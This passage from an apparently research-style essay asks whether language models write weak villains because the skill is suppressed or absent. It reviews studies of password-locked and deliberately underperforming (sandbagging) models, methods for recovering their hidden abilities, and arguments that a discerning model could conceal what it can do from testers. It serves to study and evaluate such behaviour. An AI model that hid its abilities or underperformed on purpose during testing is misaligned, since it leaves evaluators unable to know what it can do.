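In one small Qwen model, the activation was at −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the activation reached about +30, roughly 60% of the way across, and then rose steeply. An ordinary push of 40 would move the activation only to +12 and barely change accuracy, so a tester could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

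The table shows the share of the hidden ability each method recovered, as the range of averages across models. Values above 100% mean that a model did slightly better than with its password.

| Method | Multiple choice, 11 models | Code, 3 specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% | Not reported |
| Setting the position to the unlocked value | 94–101% | 92–105% |
| Setting the position to zero | 6–101% | 51–95% |
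| Adding random noise to the weights | 0–3% | Not reported |
| Using a random direction | 0–1% | About 0% |

On a general model whose coding ability was locked behind a password, the new method recovered only 39% and made the model's code worse even when the prompt included the password. Its best results also depended on knowing the unlocked value, which the researchers usually measured with the password in the prompt. In a test on hazardous knowledge, estimating that value without the password cut the recovery to about 28%. An ordinary model has no password, so using the method to test how well it can write the courtier would also require estimating the value without one.

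Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested prefills and examples as well. They used Hofstätter's locked models and other models that a prompt had told to underperform. These figures are accuracies, not shares recovered:

| Technique | Locked Mistral, base | Locked Mistral, tuned | Mistral-24B told to fail | Qwen3-32B told to fail |
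|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | 24% | 27% |
| Prefill | 57% | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Five correct examples | 58% | 51% | 16% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 68% | 64% |
| Noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 33% | 56% |

No technique worked best on every model. Five correct examples worked very well on Qwen but made Mistral-24B worse, so a tester who had tried only examples on Mistral would have missed an ability that fine-tuning brought out. On the locked models, fine-tuning did far worse than a prefill, which contradicts the earlier results. The training may have been too slight or covered the wrong material, since the study's main comparison used just four demonstrations, taken from a general-knowledge test, whereas Hofstätter's locks concerned hazardous knowledge.

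Some password-locked models resist nearly every technique for recovering their hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues also made "circuit-broken" models, with extra training that disrupts the internal activations whenever the password is missing. When Le and colleagues built their own, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the ability, although the password still restored almost all of it. On one of Hofstätter's original models, Le and colleagues' steering seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the choice of answer. However, much of the generated text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent text.

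A prefill that fails in one language may work in another. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to hide a secret word, and the best prefilled opening they had found seldom revealed it. The same opening worked very well when the prompt asked for the word in another language, apparently because the training had suppressed mainly the English word. A tester could likewise ask for the courtier's visit in French.

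### How little training should be enough

Fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as reveal one, which is why the success of the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on authors' books was hard to interpret. It is better evidence of a hidden ability if very little training is enough. Donoway and colleagues measure what a model absorbs by having it predict each example before training on it. The more an example surprises the model, the more bits it costs. Their measure is

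EDL = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) − nc

where c₁ to cₙ are the costs of the training examples and c is the average cost of a new example once training is over. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose four villain scenes take 100, 62, 60 and 60 bits to encode, and new scenes then take 60. (Real scenes would take far more.) The model has absorbed 282 − 240 = 42 bits. If the number of bits per scene instead falls gradually from 100 to 60 over a hundred scenes and averages 80, the model has absorbed 8,000 − 6,000 = 2,000 bits. In the first case, the model probably just picked up which of its existing ways of writing to use, whereas in the second it was probably learning something new.

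*Bits That Count* applied this measure to tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, and found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

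But a model also learns a format quickly, so a fast improvement can be mistaken for a revealed ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. A story has no separate answer, so readers would have to judge the courtier's cunning apart from the scene's format. A model may also get better at predicting villain scenes without getting better at writing them.

### Suppression in ordinary models

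In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, rather than models trained to hide knowledge for an experiment. The models sometimes state these facts correctly, so they must know at least some of them. The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

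The most reliable techniques were giving the model examples of truthful answers, fine-tuning it on honesty in general, and having it continue a plain text outside the chat format. Over ten answers to each question, one Qwen model normally revealed 26% of the facts, compared with 73% after fine-tuning on honesty data that never mentioned the sensitive topics. No technique removed every false answer. Some of the missing facts may be ones the model never learned, so the results don't show exactly how often the techniques miss something the model knows.

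Much of the benefit of the examples came from filling the prompt, since unrelated chats also made the answers noticeably more honest. A tester who uses dark exemplars should also try the same length of ordinary conversation as a control. If the courtier improves after a chat about gardening, the model didn't learn his methods from that chat.

This case resembles the softening of villains more than a password lock does, because the habit comes from the developer's own training. But recalling a fact is much easier than writing a deception.

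### How well the results carry over to villains

The techniques probably miss more hidden ability in fiction than on locked models. Most of the locks came from brief, narrow fine-tuning, while softened villains come from broad preference training. In Greenblatt and colleagues' toy task, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock. Some locks are also crude. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), inserting a model's internal record of a wrong password restored the ability as fully as inserting its record of the right one. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting because they did not try to protect the locks against it.

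Suppression also works differently depending on what caused it. Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from models told to fail recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in models with a trained lock. A direction that restores artificially flattened villains might likewise fail on naturally softened ones. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to make a model underperform across a whole written answer. In three of four usable runs, steering couldn't restore the ability without damaging the prose. A softened courtier is more like this case, because his kindness is spread over the whole scene.

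Most of these tasks also had answers that a program could check. Taylor and colleagues used only tests with clear right answers, and Le and colleagues did not test open-ended writing.

### A proposed experiment: locking a model's villains

An experiment could measure the miss rates for villains directly. What follows is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

Researchers would start with an open-weight model that sometimes writes convincing schemers. They would collect its best scenes for several hundred briefs, along with flat scenes for the same briefs by a weaker model. They would then use both sets to fine-tune the first model to write convincing schemers only when the prompt contains a password. Some briefs would feature loyal friends with secrets to keep, whom the model would learn to write well with or without the password, so that the password affected only villains.

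On new briefs, readers might accept 45% of the scenes written with the password and 5% of those written without it. A technique that raised the acceptance rate without the password to 25% would have recovered half of the hidden ability.

The researchers would use preference training to lock another copy, rewarding remorseful villains in many kinds of story whenever the password was missing. If a technique unlocked the fine-tuned copy but not the preference-trained one, its success on ordinary password locks would be weak evidence that it works on real chat models.

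They would also need a smaller, unlocked model whose villains are about as flat as the locked model's. If dark exemplars improved the smaller model's courtier just as much as the locked model's, the improvement would probably be coming from the exemplars and not from a hidden ability. This control is imperfect, since the smaller model might have some hidden skill too.

The people applying the techniques would not know the password or which models had a lock. They would try prefills, exemplars, best-of-n sampling, contrastive decoding, steering and fine-tuning, with the same number of drafts for each. Readers would judge the scenes in random order without knowing which technique produced them. For prefills, they would score only the text after the opening. They would say whether the widow has any reason to distrust the courtier and whether they themselves can see what he is doing.

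With 200 independent scenes per technique, an acceptance rate of 45% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. To come close to that precision, the researchers would use a hundred briefs with two drafts each rather than ten briefs with twenty.

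## How to read a success and how to read a failure

If researchers measured how often each technique works on models with and without a hidden ability, a tester could turn a result into a probability. Suppose a short prefill brings out a convincing courtier in 70% of models whose ability is suppressed. It also seems to do so in 10% of models that lack the ability, because of a lucky draft or a lenient judge. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

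odds after = odds before × P(result if suppressed) / P(result if missing)

If a tester starts at even odds of suppression, a success multiplies those odds by 70/10, giving 7 to 1, or an 88% chance of suppression. A failure multiplies them by 30/90, giving 1 to 3, or a 25% chance.

Help in the prefill makes both a success and a failure weaker evidence. If the prefill contains one of the courtier's whole speeches, half of the models that lack the ability might pass by imitating it. The probability that a model is suppressing the ability would then be only 58% after a success and still 37.5% after a failure.

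The starting odds matter too. A tester who first thinks suppression is only 20% likely, perhaps because the model is small and writes every kind of character badly, raises that estimate to 64% after a success on the original test and lowers it to 8% after a failure.

The 70% success rate for the prefill on models with a suppressed ability needs a source. Kaur recommends testing a positive control, a model known to have the ability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their tests succeed on them. A model trained to write convincing villains only when given a password could serve as the control, though real softening may be harder to undo than a password lock. If the prefill works on only 40% of ordinary models with a suppressed ability, a failure leaves the probability of suppression at 40%, not 25%.

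A failure of steering is weaker evidence of inability than a failure of fine-tuning, because steering did poorly on the locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. Suppose steering succeeds on 15% of suppressed models and 5% of the others. If a model is initially 50% likely to be suppressed, a failure lowers that probability only to 47%, while a success raises it to 75%.

### Why three failures may count as little more than one

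If three tests with the original rates all fail independently, the odds of suppression fall to 1:27, a probability of about 4%. But the tests may have failed for the same reason, such as one judge scoring all of them or a shared brief leaving out the courtier's motive. A model's refusal to write sample villains can also spoil both a steering vector and fine-tuning examples.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the judge rejects every quiet villain, however good. If the judge is sound, each test succeeds on 87.5% of suppressed models and 12.5% of the others. A single test still has overall success rates of 70% and 10%, as before. The chance of three failures is

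- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202 if the ability is suppressed
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875³ = 0.736 if it is missing

Starting from even odds, three failures lower the probability of suppression to 21.5%, hardly less than the 25% after one failure. There is also a 43% chance that the judge is at fault, so trying a fourth technique would be a poor use of the tester's time. It would be better to test the judge on some quiet villains by good novelists. If the judge accepts them and the tests share no other fault, the three failures lower the probability of suppression to 0.3%.

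Repeated attempts with one technique can overlap in the same way. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would start from scratch with a different person or random seed. A tester who spends an afternoon rewording the courtier's brief has run something close to one trial, even if the afternoon produces a hundred drafts.

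Successes can overlap too. If the tester writes the same tactic, soothing the widow's guilt, into a prefill, a set of exemplars and the fine-tuning data, and all three methods produce a courtier who uses it, the results are closer to one success than to three.

### Common patterns and their rival readings

A pattern across several tests is usually more informative than a single result. The table gives the most likely explanation for each of six patterns, assuming the tester has scored only the model's own words.

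| Result | Most likely reading | Rival reading | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefill works and the voice lasts | Suppressed: the usual opening was the obstacle | The opening supplied the only tactic the scene needed | Change what the courtier wants from the widow |
| A prefill works and the voice fades | Suppressed: the trained default returns | The model can't keep a deception going, or the inserted text disturbed it | Give a well-meaning character an equal secret |
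| Only dark exemplars work | Suppressed by a default that only strong evidence shifts | The model borrowed its tactics from the passages | Look for tactics that no passage contains |
| Good drafts are rare but real | Suppressed, if most failed drafts never attempt the deception | The skill is unreliable and a few drafts were lucky | Count the attempts among the failures |
| Steering adds cruelty without cunning | The vector carried only cruelty, so cunning remains untested | The model can't write cunning | Steer with a vector for graceful concealment |
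| Only fine-tuning works | Missing at the effort spent on the other techniques | Suppressed, but too deeply for prompts to reach | Find out how little training is enough |

The villain's fading voice has several plausible causes, and the loyal friend who hides the murder to protect the widow can help separate them. Suppose a trained default against villains, a lack of skill and a reaction to foreign text are equally likely at first. The courtier then confesses, but the friend keeps the secret. If this happens in 60% of cases caused by the default and 15% of cases with either of the other causes, the default becomes 67% likely and the others about 17% each. The result is useful evidence for the default, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the cause is something else.

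When only fine-tuning works, it matters what the model trained on. Li and Liu note that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy whatever its examples contain, so it can amplify something the model already did occasionally or introduce something new. They recommend comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected samples. A tester can adapt this by training one copy of the model on ten of its own best courtier scenes, picked from many drafts, and another on ten scenes by novelists. If both improve equally, the model probably already had most of what it needed. If only the copy trained on novelists improves, their scenes may have taught it something new.

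The amount of training matters as well, because a hidden ability should need very little to bring it out. *Bits That Count* did not test fiction, though, so nobody knows how many scenes would count as "very little" for writing a villain.

### When the willingness returns but the craft does not

Many results will be mixed. The courtier stops confessing and starts lying, but he lies badly. It helps to split the rate of good scenes into two parts:

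P(good scene) = P(attempt) × P(good scene if attempted)

An attempt is a draft in which the courtier really tries to deceive the widow. Suppose a model attempts this in 10% of its drafts and succeeds in 20% of those attempts, so that 2% of all drafts are good. One technique raises the attempt rate to 80% without changing the success rate, which makes 16% of drafts good. Another raises the success rate to 80% without changing the attempt rate, which makes 8% good. The first technique produces more good drafts, even though it improves only the model's willingness to write the deception and not its ability.

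The success rate among attempts can be misleading because the few attempts a model makes by default may come from the easiest briefs. If a technique makes it attempt the hard ones too, its success rate may fall even though its skill hasn't changed. The tester should therefore compare success rates only on briefs the model attempted both with and without the technique.

A test can also miss the difference because it scores menace but not cunning, as Ghate and colleagues' test of Lord Malachar did. A model could pass such a test with a villain who never has a plan.

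Jun and colleagues' contrastive decoding produced a mixed result of this kind. It made villains more faithful but didn't improve the stories. This doesn't show that the model lacks the craft, because the method does little to help it portray a schemer's self-control.

A smaller gap between moral and immoral scenes is an improvement only if the immoral scenes got better. In their comparison using Qwen3-8B, an ordinary instruction to stay in character narrowed the gap to 3.63 points, further than contrastive decoding did, but mostly by making the moral scenes 1.55 points worse. The instruction improved the immoral scenes by only 0.82 points, compared with 3.69 for contrastive decoding.

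### Defaults that fit neither word

Some people would reject the choice between "unwilling" and "unable". "Unwilling" suggests that the model could write the villain if it chose to, and "unable" suggests that it lacks the skill. A very strong learned default fits neither word, because the model doesn't decide against writing a cunning courtier, yet no ordinary prompt will get it to write one.

A person's accent is a fair comparison. Someone may hear the difference between her own vowels and a Londoner's, and imitate a sentence perfectly, yet return to her usual accent within a minute. It would be odd to call her unwilling to speak like a Londoner, but "unable" isn't quite right either, because a month with a voice coach might be enough to make the accent stick.

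Dierking and colleagues found something similar in Llama, where answers that looked like inability mostly recovered after a little training on a related task. Under the definitions used here, a default counts as suppression if a modest intervention overcomes it, so the label depends on what "modest" means.

The objection is right about the words, but the distinction still matters in practice. A novelist needs a better prompt if her model has a weak default, an open-weight model and a little training if the default is strong, and a great deal of training or another model if the skill is missing. Reporting how much prompting or training a convincing villain took is more useful than arguing over whether the model was unwilling.

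### "You didn't try hard enough"

Someone who believes in suppression can explain away any failure by saying that the tester didn't work hard enough to elicit a convincing villain, since there is always another prompt to try. If no result could count against the belief, the tests are pointless.

Safety researchers have the same difficulty when they test for dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be a way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) goes further and argues formally that tests of behaviour can show a model has at least a certain ability, but can't set an upper limit unless the model cooperates, because a sufficiently discerning model can behave exactly like one without the ability. That argument concerns models that conceal what they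 can do. Nothing suggests that models soften villains to fool a tester, but a learned default of softening them can also look just like a lack of skill.

Someone who believes the model lacks the ability has an equally convenient excuse. They can attribute every success to the tester's help. Both excuses are sometimes correct, so the remedy has to limit them without forbidding them.

Before starting, the tester writes down how many drafts, wordings, exemplars and training examples the test allows. A failure then supports a claim such as "this model doesn't write a convincing deceiver within 300 drafts over 30 wordings, with no more help than a neutral first sentence". Anyone can refute that claim by getting a convincing deceiver from the model within the same limits. Getting one after 50,000 drafts wouldn't refute it, because the claim covers only the first 300.

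*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests putting in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, though it treats the right amount as an open question. For fiction, the natural equivalent is a motivated novelist, who might spend a weekend on prompts and read a few hundred drafts but probably wouldn't train a model.

**Predictions should be stated in advance.** If the ability is suppressed, a technique that weakens the model's default against villains should improve the courtier more than the loyal friend. If the model lacks the skill to write deception, both should stay weak. Someone who still believes in suppression after both stay weak can propose a deeper kind, but has to say what new result would count against it. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study of how post-training narrows the variety of a model's writing, predicted, for example, that variety would drop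 from the base model to the fine-tuned one and again after preference training. It did not predict whether preference training or the final reinforcement learning would reduce variety more, so it labelled that comparison exploratory.

A tester can define ability relative to effort by extending Li and Liu's idea of a stated budget and reporting the success rate at several levels of effort. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* did this, measuring effort by the number of parameters that training could change. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, and training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters was enough for 95% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A similar curve for villains would make it harder for testers to get the answer they want by choosing a tiny or enormous budget.

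The tester also needs a rule for when to stop, and can easily adapt the one Kaur derives for deciding whether to release a model. Let L be the loss from giving up on a model that has the ability, divided by the loss from continuing with one that lacks it. The tester should stop once the odds of suppression fall to 1/L. If the loss from giving up wrongly is nine times as large, the tester should stop at odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Starting from even odds, two independent failures of the original test lower the odds to exactly 1 to 9.

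No test, including these measures, can prove that an ability is absent at every level of effort, but a novelist choosing a model doesn't need that proof.

### The study that would decide most

The most useful study would compare villains with equally complex heroes, follow one model from its base version to its final one, try every technique at a stated budget, and have people judge the scenes without knowing their source. Searches found no study of villain fiction that did all this. Jun and colleagues come closest. They used rewritten heroes and tested three stages of one model, but they did not test the base model, tried few techniques, relied mainly on a model as judge, and used role-played conversations.

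**Paired heroes.** Yi and colleagues argue that villains are more complex to play because their ambition and cunning have to serve malicious ends. Their villains also have more traits, averaging about 6.8 compared with 6.2 for the paragons. Jun and colleagues matched their characters better. Their immoral profiles were slightly shorter than the moral ones, averaging 142 separate facts compared with 155, though a count of facts doesn't show how many secrets a character has to keep.

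Each villain in the study should therefore have a hero with the same secret and the same task. The courtier must persuade the widow to refuse an examination of the body because it would expose him. The loyal friend must persuade her too, because the real poisoner will kill her if she learns the truth. Two further characters, a brutal creditor and an honest physician, have nothing to hide. With all four, the researchers can separate the difficulty of villainy from the difficulty of deceit. Invented acceptance rates might look like this:

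| | Nothing to hide | Must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 60% | 35% |
| Villain | 50% | 10% |

The courtier, a deceitful villain, scores 50 points lower than the honest physician. Deceit lowers the score by 25 points even for a hero, villainy lowers it by 10 even without deceit, and combining the two lowers it by another 15. Comparing only these two characters would therefore make the whole gap look like an effect of villainy. If professional writers working from the same briefs show the same extra loss from the combination, deceitful villains are hard to write. If they don't, the model has a particular problem with them.

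The researchers would compare stages of training using an open-weight model whose developer has released a version from every stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* used four versions of OLMo-2: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after preference training and the final model. It gave the base model plain text and the others a chat format, which is sensible but means that format changes along with training. To test villains, the later versions should write in both formats. The base model may write worse stories of every kind, so the researchers should mainly compare villains with heroes from the same stage.

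**Techniques.** One possible set of budgets, which the researchers would fix before seeing any results, is:

| Technique | Budget for each brief | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | One sentence with no deceit in it | The same sentence for the hero |
| Exemplars | Five dark passages with unrelated plots | Five equally good passages that aren't dark |
| Best-of-n sampling | 100 drafts over ten wordings | A randomly chosen draft |
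| Contrastive decoding | One strength, chosen on other briefs | The hero's goal removed in the same way |
| Steering | One vector and strength, chosen on other briefs | Random vectors of the same size |
| Fine-tuning | Ten of the model's own best villain scenes | Ten of its own best hero scenes |

**Blind readers.** Agreement between readers may be poor. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated 100 pieces of model-written fiction. Their agreement on characterisation was 0.077, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If that figure is roughly the reliability r of one reader, the average of k readers has a reliability of

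kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

and it would take 28 readers to reach 0.7. If narrower questions raised each reader's reliability to 0.3, six would be enough.

Comparing conditions is easier than ranking single scenes, because individual disagreements partly average out. The same three people agreed only a little more on craft (0.232). Yet they rated craft higher in 34 of 50 matched pairs when the model had received all its instructions at once, and lower in 10. Matched pairs would suit the villain study for the same reason.

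The full study would still take 3,200 hours of reading, before any controls. To measure the invented 15-point loss with a standard error of 5 points, the researchers would need about 320 independent briefs for each of the four kinds of character. Testing the four stages without help and the six techniques on the final model makes ten conditions, or 12,800 scenes. Three readers would read each scene, at five minutes per reading. A first study could compare only the base and final models without help, which would take 640 hours.

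The researchers would publish their predictions beforehand:

- If post-training suppresses the ability, the courtier should nearly match the friend in the base model, fall behind during post-training, and recover with a technique that supplies no tactics.
- If the model never learned to write deception, both men should be weak at every stage, and no technique within the budget should help much.
- If post-training has damaged the ability, the courtier should do well in the base model and badly in the final one, and stay weak under every technique.

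The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because very deep suppression would look the same. The researchers could then train the final model further in measured steps and see whether it quickly recovers the ability to write the courtier convincingly or has to learn it from the beginning.
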